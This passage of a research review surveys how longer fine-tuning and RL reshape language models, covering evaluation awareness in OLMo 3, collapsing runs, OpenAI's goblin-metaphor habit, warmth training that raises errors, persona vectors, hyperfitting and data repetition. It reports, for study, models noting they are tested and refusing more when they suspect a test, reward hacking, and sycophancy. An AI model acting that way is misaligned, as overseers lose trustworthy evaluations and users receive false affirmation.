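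This drift makes it harder to measure evaluation awareness. A search for "test" or "evaluation" would miss a remark about watchers, and the same word can mean different things at two checkpoints. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many answers by hand to notice the new meanings. They found unusual words by comparing how often the model used them with how often they appear in ordinary web text.

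It is also unclear how literally to take the reasoning. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* quotes the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" from one transcript and compares looking for a single coherent story in such text to reading tea leaves. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a reply, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The rise from 2 to 20.6 percent is a change in what the model wrote, which does not by itself show its motives.

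### Three more weeks of RL

OpenAI has seen similar increases in newer runs, but outside researchers cannot examine its checkpoints as they can for OLMo 3. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model and the later OLMo 3.1 share a base model and training data, and differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of duration alone. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which references to being tested appeared nearly twice as often in the later model's output.

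Bharadwaj and Kirk gave the same 444 harmful requests to ten checkpoints of the longer run, from step 50 to step 2,300, and collected eight answers to each request. Between the first and last checkpoints, mentions of being tested increased by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, a benchmark with more realistic prompts and the lowest rates of such mentions. The increase was uneven, but the rates mostly rose and fell together across the five benchmarks, so the unevenness is less likely to be random noise.

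SFT had already raised the rate substantially, probably because 21 percent of the SFT answers to a set of safety prompts contained such remarks. The next stage, preference training, lowered it sharply, and RL then raised it again, so some of the rise during RL may be a return of behaviour learned in SFT. A flaw in the reward could also have contributed, because the model trained on the same tasks throughout. The developers have not released the answers the model wrote during RL, so nobody else can check which ones earned high rewards.

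Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. In the Goodfire study, 3 to 6 percent of answers mentioned being tested, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among these answers than among the others. Even at the upper end of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point. The comparison also mixes different requests, and those that look like tests may be easier to refuse anyway. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same request, the difference was modest and tended to grow during RL, though it varied widely between checkpoints.

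The problem can be more serious in other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

### Runs that collapse

A long run can also fail completely. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems, play Twenty Questions and handle customer-service requests. The score eventually fell to zero in every run.

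One method uses a single model in three roles, each with its own prompt. The model first chooses an action, then predicts what will follow and criticises the action, and finally writes an improved version. Training teaches it to predict better and to produce the improved action on the first attempt. But the method never directly trains the model to follow the prompt for writing improvements, and the model gradually became worse at following such instructions. Poor improvements then become the next training targets, so the decline probably reinforces itself. This can happen even if the final score measures success correctly. Because the updates are supervised fine-tuning on answers the model has revised, the result is weak evidence about ordinary RL with PPO or GRPO.

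Hong and colleagues do not report when the collapse began, and the length of their standard runs is uncertain. They describe 30,720 gradient steps with 1,024 examples each, but their list of settings has 30 iterations at that batch size. Thirty times 1,024 is 30,720, so that figure may be the total number of examples.

The researchers prevented the collapse with two KL penalties, which kept the model's responses to the untrained prompts close to the original model's. The model could then train for longer, but its final performance did not improve significantly, so they left the penalties out of the standard method and stopped training before the forgetting became noticeable.

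The training score doesn't reliably show when to end a run. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, the score can rise through reward hacking while real accuracy falls, and it can lag behind real ability by about 50 to 100 steps. With methods such as GRPO, it can also read zero when all the answers to a prompt do equally well, while the model is still learning, so a developer who stops after 50 flat steps may stop too soon.

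A separate test avoids these faults only if it is large enough. *What Broke & Why* recommends using at least 500 questions to choose a checkpoint. With 500 questions and accuracy near 50 percent, the margin of error is ±4.4 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

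## Goblin metaphors and other shifts of tone

A reward can also teach a model a habit that is merely odd. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for a playful personality in ChatGPT. Changes of tone can also do harm. Models made more factual errors after researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained them to sound warmer.

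### A reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find these increases alarming at the time, and it does not give the underlying rates.

The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, mainly when users chose ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. The prompt explains part of this difference, and people who chose Nerdy may also have asked about different things.

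The model's use of creature words had grown over several releases, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

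That figure counts datasets and does not show how large the advantage was. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, rather than because of the goblins themselves. OpenAI could check this by replacing the goblin in an answer with a plainer metaphor and scoring the answer again.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, although the Nerdy reward applied only to answers written with it. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures over training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute increases could still be very different. If the share of answers with a goblin rose from 1 to 5 percent with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.05 percent without it, both would have risen fivefold, but answers without the prompt would still almost never mention one.

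One possible reason for the equal rise lies in how a model computes probabilities. It gives each possible next token a score, and adding an amount b to one token's score changes the odds of that token as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^b

If training added 1.6 to the score of "goblin" in every context, rare mentions would become about five times as common with or without the prompt. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights in both conditions, but OpenAI did not test for it. Another reward could also have favoured creatures in ordinary answers. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run.

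### From one model to the next

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that starts when RL rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then writes that word more often in its RL answers. Developers reuse some of these answers as SFT data, and training on them makes the word even more likely, without any reward at that stage.

The loop would explain why the habit persisted after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Use of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after the retirement. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a habit too. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5,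 yet the model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had outside Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against using them to the prompt that Codex gives the model.

The loop's contribution is uncertain because OpenAI does not say how many SFT examples came from Nerdy answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the loop as the reason the habit spread to other modes, but OpenAI writes only that later training can spread a habit in this way. Measuring the effect would require training two copies of one model, one on the original SFT data and one on the filtered data. OpenAI has published neither such a comparison nor the data, so outside researchers cannot check the explanation.

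The growth of the goblin habit from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 does not show that longer training strengthens it, because these are separate models that may differ in data, rewards and much else. The loop could make a habit grow from one model to the next even if every training run were short. The only evidence from within training is the rise in goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI does not state how many steps that rise covers.

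Counting a word is also not enough to show that a model overuses it. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. It proposes reporting the share of answers that contain the expression and the share in which it is out of place. If 100 of 10,000 answers mention frogs and 90 of those are about biology, the two shares are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The paper reviews evidence up to 1 October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements for the newest models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's later models still have the habit.

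Goblin metaphors are easy to notice, but other shifts of tone can be harder to detect. Wu and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too ready to validate its users. OpenAI's standard evaluations had not detected the change.

### Warmer answers and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested a change of tone under controlled conditions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They published an extended version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Sycophancy here means affirming a user's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

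They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping its content. They instructed it to show empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings. They then used SFT to train five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. They trained the four open models with LoRA for ten epochs at a batch size of 16. One epoch took roughly 100 or 230 steps, depending on whether a training example was a whole conversation or a single reply.

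To measure warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-2, a small older language model, to calculate how probable an answer is after different openings. In simplified form:

warmth = ln [ p(answer | "My friend said") / p(answer | "The stranger said") ]

An answer that is three times as probable after the first opening scores 1.1. In all five models, warmth rose sharply during the first two epochs and then levelled off. The researchers therefore compared each original model with its two-epoch version.

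The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories, and 4.9 on trivia. A regression that controls for model and task puts the average rise at 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages and probably describes particular models and harder prompts.

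Warm models made about 7 points more errors than the originals on plain questions. The gap rose to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Only about 4 of those 11 points therefore come from a greater tendency to agree.

General forgetting does not explain these errors well. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models and the originals refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models' answers were shorter, but the average rise in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for this.

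The most useful control is training models to be colder instead of warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on them with the same settings. The *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The effect of cold training on error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, and the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition. In the three-model comparison, 79 percent of the differences between warm and cold models were statistically significant.

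The control is less exact for GPT-4o. Cold training was unstable at the learning rate used for warm training (0.25 times the default), so the researchers lowered it to 0.1 times the default. The cold model may have made fewer errors partly because its updates were smaller. This objection does not apply to the other two models. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, so the control does not show which feature of the warm replies increases errors.

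Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt also increased errors, though less consistently than training did. When the user stated a false belief, performance dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. The link between a warm tone and agreement was therefore probably present in these models before fine-tuning strengthened it.

It is still unclear whether longer warmth training causes more errors. The researchers saved checkpoints for up to ten epochs but compared errors only before training and after two. Errors may have levelled off along with warmth or kept rising as the models overfitted. Running the four factual tests on the later checkpoints would show which happened.

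### Early and gradual changes

Warmth levelled off within two epochs of SFT, but mentions of goblins kept rising during RL. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) compares the two methods more directly, using models that can either reason at length before answering or reply at once. It measures how much training in the direct mode brings back the style of the reasoning mode. With SFT on reasoning written by another model, the shift had reached its final size by the earliest checkpoint tested, whereas it grew throughout training with GRPO.

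The paper's explanation is that SFT examples show the whole style from the first step, so the model can copy it quickly. In RL, the style builds up only as the model happens to use it and earns a reward. This could also explain the contrast between the warmth and goblin cases, although they differ in many other ways.

The SFT shift also depended on how well the training text matched the model's own style. The text resembled the Qwen models' existing reasoning, but MiniCPM4.1-8B reasons in a different style, and most of its SFT checkpoints lost accuracy and moved away from the reasoning mode.

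A trait absent from the training data can take longer to appear. *Objective Matters*, the comparison of six training objectives mentioned earlier, also measured changes in personality. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K mathematics with budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The batch size was fixed at 2, so a larger budget meant more steps. The test measured how likely the model was to give answers typical of a manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person.

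With ordinary SFT, most personality changes stayed within the margin of error at small and medium token budgets and became pronounced only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. *Objective Matters* concludes that personality changes require sustained training. As with insecure code, the result does not establish a threshold, because a gradual change could become detectable only late in training. The change was also narrow, as scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed stable.

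A KL penalty and ORPO each almost entirely prevented the personality change. ORPO combines SFT with a term that favours a preferred answer over a rejected one. But the ORPO runs used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which ordinary SFT did not, so their stability may come from this additional safety training as much as from the objective.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a change of personality in a model's internal activations. Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested Self-SFT, introduced persona vectors for this purpose. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and record its activations in both cases. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

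v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

To see how far fine-tuning has moved a model towards the trait, one can run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and calculate

shift = (mean activation after training − mean activation before) · v / ‖v‖

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and dividing by the length of v removes the effect of its size. Suppose v is (2, 0) and training moves the average activation from (1, 1) to (1.5, 4). The difference is (0.5, 3), and the shift is (0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 2, or 0.5. The larger change in the second number does not affect the result because it is unrelated to the trait.

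According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that the vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Steering a model along a vector could produce or suppress the corresponding trait. On this account, emergent misalignment after training on insecure code is largely a shift along the evil vector.

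A vector is more useful for choosing a checkpoint the more closely the internal shift follows behaviour. Suppose a developer ranks checkpoints by their shift and again by how often they show the trait unprompted. If the correlation between the two rankings is 0.95, the shift puts the checkpoints in nearly the right order. If it is 0.5, the shift accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ranks, so the developer could not rely on it to choose between two similar checkpoints.

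A model's activations can also shift without any visible change in its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a student model can pick up a trait, such as a preference for owls, by training on a teacher's outputs. During ordinary SFT, the student's activations moved steadily along the trait's direction. A penalty that kept this movement within narrow bounds cut a Llama student's preference for owls from 17.8 to 0.6 percent. Even without the penalty, the student hardly showed the other traits, although its activations had moved towards them. Such a shift might be an early sign of a trait, or the trait might never appear.

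Comparing checkpoints in this way works only if the vector keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. Vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 could still steer the finished 7-billion-parameter instruction model, although the vectors kept changing for much of pretraining.

A developer also has to name a trait before computing its vector. OpenAI began counting mentions of goblins only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to include the word in their check.

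## Cases in which longer training helps

Some models improve when developers train them well past the point where validation loss stops falling, and the improvement can extend to subjects outside the training data. Longer training therefore does not always make a model worse, although much of the evidence so far concerns what models lose. Most of the evidence of improvement comes from tests of reasoning or fluent writing, which do not show whether the same models still refused the same requests or kept the same tone.

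### InstructGPT

OpenAI saw such an improvement while training InstructGPT, a series of models that follow instructions. The first stage was SFT of GPT-3. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs raised both their reward-model scores and people's preference ratings. OpenAI therefore chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score. The judged scores on Baseten's tasks also held through eight epochs while validation loss rose.

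Repetition did not help every model in the project. The reward model, which learned from people's comparisons between answers, overfitted within a single pass when the developers shuffled all the comparisons together. Comparisons from the same labelling task were so closely related that one pass already amounted to repetition. The preference ratings also measure only how well the SFT models did the job they were trained for, so they are better evidence that validation loss is an unreliable guide than that longer training helps on unrelated tasks.

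### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took overfitting much further. They trained four language models, with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters, on only 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. Training lasted 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps. The models then continued texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. Models usually write badly this way because they get stuck repeating a phrase or sentence.

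Human readers compared each continuation with the original text. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the model's version or judged it equally good. Text lengths are in tokens and include the opening the model continued. In the sampling column, the original model drew each token at random from the more probable ones.

| Model | Text length | Original, greedy | Original, sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
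|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 37.7 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 256 | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 35.0 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |

Hyperfitting greatly improved greedy decoding, but on the shorter texts it was no better than sampling. On the longer texts, hyperfitted Llama led sampling by 4.4 points, which is at most about two standard errors with 900 ratings per model. DeepSeek's lead of 9.6 points is more convincing. Hyperfitting therefore mainly fixes a weakness of greedy decoding, with some further benefit in longer texts.

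Fewer than 2 percent of the models' texts contained more than ten consecutive tokens from the training data, and preventing such copying hardly changed the ratings. The benefit also extended beyond fiction. Llama 3.1 8B's rating on news rose from 24.8 to 40.8 percent, nearly the same as its new rating on fiction. Training on BBC News instead of fiction raised the average over all three kinds of text from 40.7 to 66.3 percent, so the choice of data mattered a great deal even with such extreme overfitting.

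### Sharper predictions and a new first choice

Hyperfitting made the models much worse at predicting other people's text. On the 300 original texts, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose from 13 to 103. Perplexity is calculated from the loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A rise in perplexity from 13 to 103 means that the typical probability the model gave to the actual next token fell from about 7.6 to 1 percent. Meanwhile, the average probability of its first choice rose from 48 to 74 percent. The model had become more confident even where its first choice differed from the actual next token.

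That can happen without any drop in quality, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one good wording has a large loss whenever an author chose a different one. The same effect may explain Baseten's runs.

Sharpening alone cannot explain the improvement, though, because greedy decoding depends only on which token comes first, not on how far ahead it is. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, examined this in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They compared a hyperfitted version with the original at a lower temperature, a number T that divides every token's score z before the model turns the scores into probabilities:

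p(token) ∝ e^(z/T)

Setting the original model's temperature to about 0.59 made its predictions as concentrated as the hyperfitted model's, but 60 percent of its word pairs were still repeats, compared with 14 percent for the hyperfitted model. Under greedy decoding, changing the temperature cannot reduce repetition, because dividing all scores by the same number leaves the same token with the highest score.

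The hyperfitted model's first choice of token matched the original's at only 57 percent of steps. In a sample of 256 steps, 13 percent of the tokens it chose were outside the original's top ten. Li and colleagues also tried adding a fixed bonus to the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most. Large bonuses made repetition worse, so hyperfitting promotes different words depending on the context, rather than simply favouring certain words everywhere.

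Even with hyperfitting, training longer eventually stops helping. Li and colleagues trained for 260 epochs, but the variety of the models' vocabulary nearly doubled by epoch 20 and usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140. The benefit also varied between models. Updating all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B barely changed its share of repeated word pairs (from 66 to 65 percent), whereas training only its last five layers with LoRA reduced the share to 21 percent.

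### Hyperfitted chat models

Carlsson and colleagues also hyperfitted the chat versions of DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These had less to gain because instruction tuning had already made them less repetitive. In the last 96 tokens of longer texts, the share of distinct tokens rose from 56 to 62 percent for the Llama chat model and from 35 to 63 percent for the base model. The models were only tested on continuing texts without an instruction, so the results do not show whether they still followed instructions.

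The chat models lost some knowledge. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.9 to 64.4 percent, and DeepSeek's from 51.8 to 50.9. The base version of Llama lost 6.4 points.

Carlsson and colleagues describe the effect on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, as very small in most cases, but their figures for the base version of Llama show large changes. Without worked examples, its accuracy fell from 58.9 to 27.1 percent at judging whether two questions mean the same, and from 71.0 to 42.0 percent at judging whether a passage answers a question. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Some other scores rose, including one from zero to 64.6 percent, which also suggests a change in answer format more than a change in understanding.

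Li and colleagues extended their tests to two larger instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They acknowledge that their measures of vocabulary and repetition do not capture factual accuracy or coherence. A hyperfitted chat model could therefore write varied, fluent text and still be a worse assistant.

### A few hundred reasoning examples, many times

The strongest evidence for repetition comes from training models to reason. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models that had only been pretrained. The training data were answers with long written reasoning, covering mathematics, code, instructions and general conversation. In the main comparison, every run had 51,200 updates of one example each, so they could compare one epoch on 51,200 examples with 128 epochs on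 400. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule.

The tests were GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
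| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after a single epoch on 51,200. Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for the single-epoch run in every run, so the comparison does not put single-epoch training at a disadvantage.

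The Qwen models did best at 8 or 16 epochs, and Qwen3-4B had lost most of its advantage by 128. Since the later rows have fewer distinct examples, either the repetition or the lack of variety could explain the decline. The researchers suggest stopping training when the model's top prediction matches nearly every token of the training answers. By 32 epochs all three models had reached 100 percent on this measure. Olmo's accuracy then stayed level, but Qwen3-4B was most accurate when it matched 96 percent of tokens and got worse as it approached 100.

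The table compares repetition with new data at a fixed number of updates, so it doesn't show the effect of longer training. In another experiment, the researchers trained Olmo3-7B for either 6,400 or 25,600 updates on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. On 3,200 examples, going from 2 epochs to 8 raised average accuracy from 17.3 to 33.3 percent. On 1,600 examples, going from 4 to 16 raised it from 22.1 to 35.5 percent, and on 800, going from 8 to 32 raised it from 25.4 to 30.1 percent. Training four times as long on the same data helped in all three cases, but the gain was smaller when the shorter run already repeated the data more. The average includes GPQA, which tests science, so part of the gain is on a subject outside the training data.

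### Finishing an answer

Much of the gain from repetition came from the models finishing more of their answers, because an answer that breaks off before its conclusion counts as wrong. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens, but Olmo3-7B finished only 24 percent of its answers after one epoch, compared with about 89 percent after 32.

Kopiczko and colleagues tested Olmo3-7B on GPQA, where it wrote 792 answers at each setting. After one epoch it finished 244 of them, and 43 percent of these were correct. After 16 epochs it finished 781, and 41 percent were correct. Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so more repetition seems to have taught the model to finish its answers more than to reason better. The repetition may still have improved its reasoning somewhat, because the questions that the one-epoch model finished answering could have been easier. Forcing both models to give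 an answer at the token limit would help separate the two effects.

Both runs processed 51,200 complete answers, each with an ending, but the model learned to stop only when it was trained on the same answers repeatedly. The number of endings processed therefore does not explain the difference, and the researchers leave the cause as an open problem.

Training on incorrect solutions worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs on incorrect solutions, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 29.3 percent on GPQA, compared with 37.3 and 23.4 percent after training on correct ones. This fits the researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has. But the incorrect solutions may have come from harder problems, so the comparison does not show that correctness is irrelevant.

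The only test of forgetting was MMLU. Olmo3-7B lost some accuracy both when it trained repeatedly on 200 examples and when it trained once on each of a growing number of examples, but it lost less with repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues conclude that repetition offers a strictly better trade-off. That goes beyond their evidence, because they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The model did not have to write anything, so the test would not detect a change in tone or a failure to follow instructions. Still, the result agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that eight passes over 2,500 reasoning examples led to a higher IFEval score than one pass over 20,000.

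### Three weeks of prolonged RL

Longer RL can also keep improving a model, though developers may have to intervene along the way. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, with rewards based on a program's check or a known answer.

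The paper describes training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but this is hard to reconcile with the computing time. Even 100,000 steps would leave 18 seconds per step, in which the model had to write 4,096 answers of up to about 8,000 tokens each. Counting each of the four weight updates per batch as a step would make the figure less implausible.

When the researchers continued the first run unchanged, the score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply, so they reset the reference model, the fixed copy they use to calculate the KL penalty. At first the reference is the original model, and as training moves the model away from it, the penalty can outweigh the reward. A reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained model, so the penalty starts again from zero. It also clears the optimiser's stored averages. The penalty still limits how far the model moves between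 resets, but it no longer limits how far the model ends up from the original.

Over eight consecutive training runs, the researchers changed other parts of the training besides the reference. In the third run they added instruction-following problems. The model later began to repeat its answers without ending them, so they added a penalty for unfinished answers. Later they doubled the number of answers per problem, and in the last run they allowed longer answers. The final model is therefore evidence that long training can keep producing gains when researchers monitor and adjust it, but not that more steps with fixed settings would have done so.

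Liu and colleagues report improvements of 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction-following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Their results section gives slightly higher figures for three of these. Part of the gain in logic puzzles came from better formatting. The original model often put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags, even on simple arithmetic.

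The tests mostly contain new problems of familiar kinds. The puzzle test used the same 96 tasks as the training data, and the instruction data followed the format of IFEval. The developers also used parts of the test benchmarks, including AIME 2024, GPQA and IFEval, to decide when to reset or change a run, which could make the final scores somewhat too high. They did not monitor AIME 2025, so it is a cleaner test.

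### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. A single-attempt score cannot distinguish the two. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If RL raises the single-attempt success rate to 60 percent, the model has become more reliable at finding an answer it could already find. To show that training added a new ability, a researcher would need problems that the trained model solves and the original model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

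RL can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. If it makes the model concentrate on one method, the model may no longer solve problems that need another, even as its average success rate on a single attempt rises. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that report such a narrowing.

Liu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts to estimate the single-attempt score, so their main results do not settle the question. Their method also skips problems that the model always fails, because these give RL nothing to reinforce. On some kinds of puzzle, the model often made no real progress, which they attribute to missing skills or background knowledge. This only partly supports the reliability view, because a model may begin to solve a few problems it could not solve before as it improves, and RL can then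 reinforce those successes.

Repetition in SFT also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. On AIME 2024, Olmo3-7B's share rose from 46.7 percent after one epoch to 80.0 percent after 16 epochs. But an unfinished attempt cannot count as a success, so this rise, like the gain in average accuracy, may come from the model finishing more of its attempts.

### Unfamiliar environments and untested behaviour

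Gains from RL can be much smaller when the task itself is unfamiliar. Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with RL in one of five environments, such as an online shop or a simulated household, and tested them in all five. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 51 points in the environment it had trained in and 3 points in the others. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points and 3 points, respectively. Some scores fell. For example, training the larger model in a grid world cut its score in the online shop from 28.6 to 10.3.

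This comparison varies the environment rather than the length of training, so it does not show whether a longer run would have transferred better or worse. Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments one after another, and report gains in the later ones with minimal forgetting of the earlier ones. This form of longer training helps, but each extension brought new tasks.

The studies of repetition and prolonged RL provide almost no evidence about safety. Kopiczko and colleagues began with pretrained models, which had no safety training to lose. Liu and colleagues included no refusal test among their benchmarks. Their instruction-following gain is also a poor guide to performance on open-ended requests, since the 8-billion-parameter model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on checkable instructions got better at following those instructions but worse on AlpacaEval 2.

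Testing whether hyperfitted chat models still refuse harmful requests would be particularly useful. Hyperfitting changed TinyLlama's most probable next token at more than 40% of positions, and refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. If hyperfitting changes those tokens as much in a chat model, 5,000 training steps on harmless fiction could weaken its refusals even as its writing improves.
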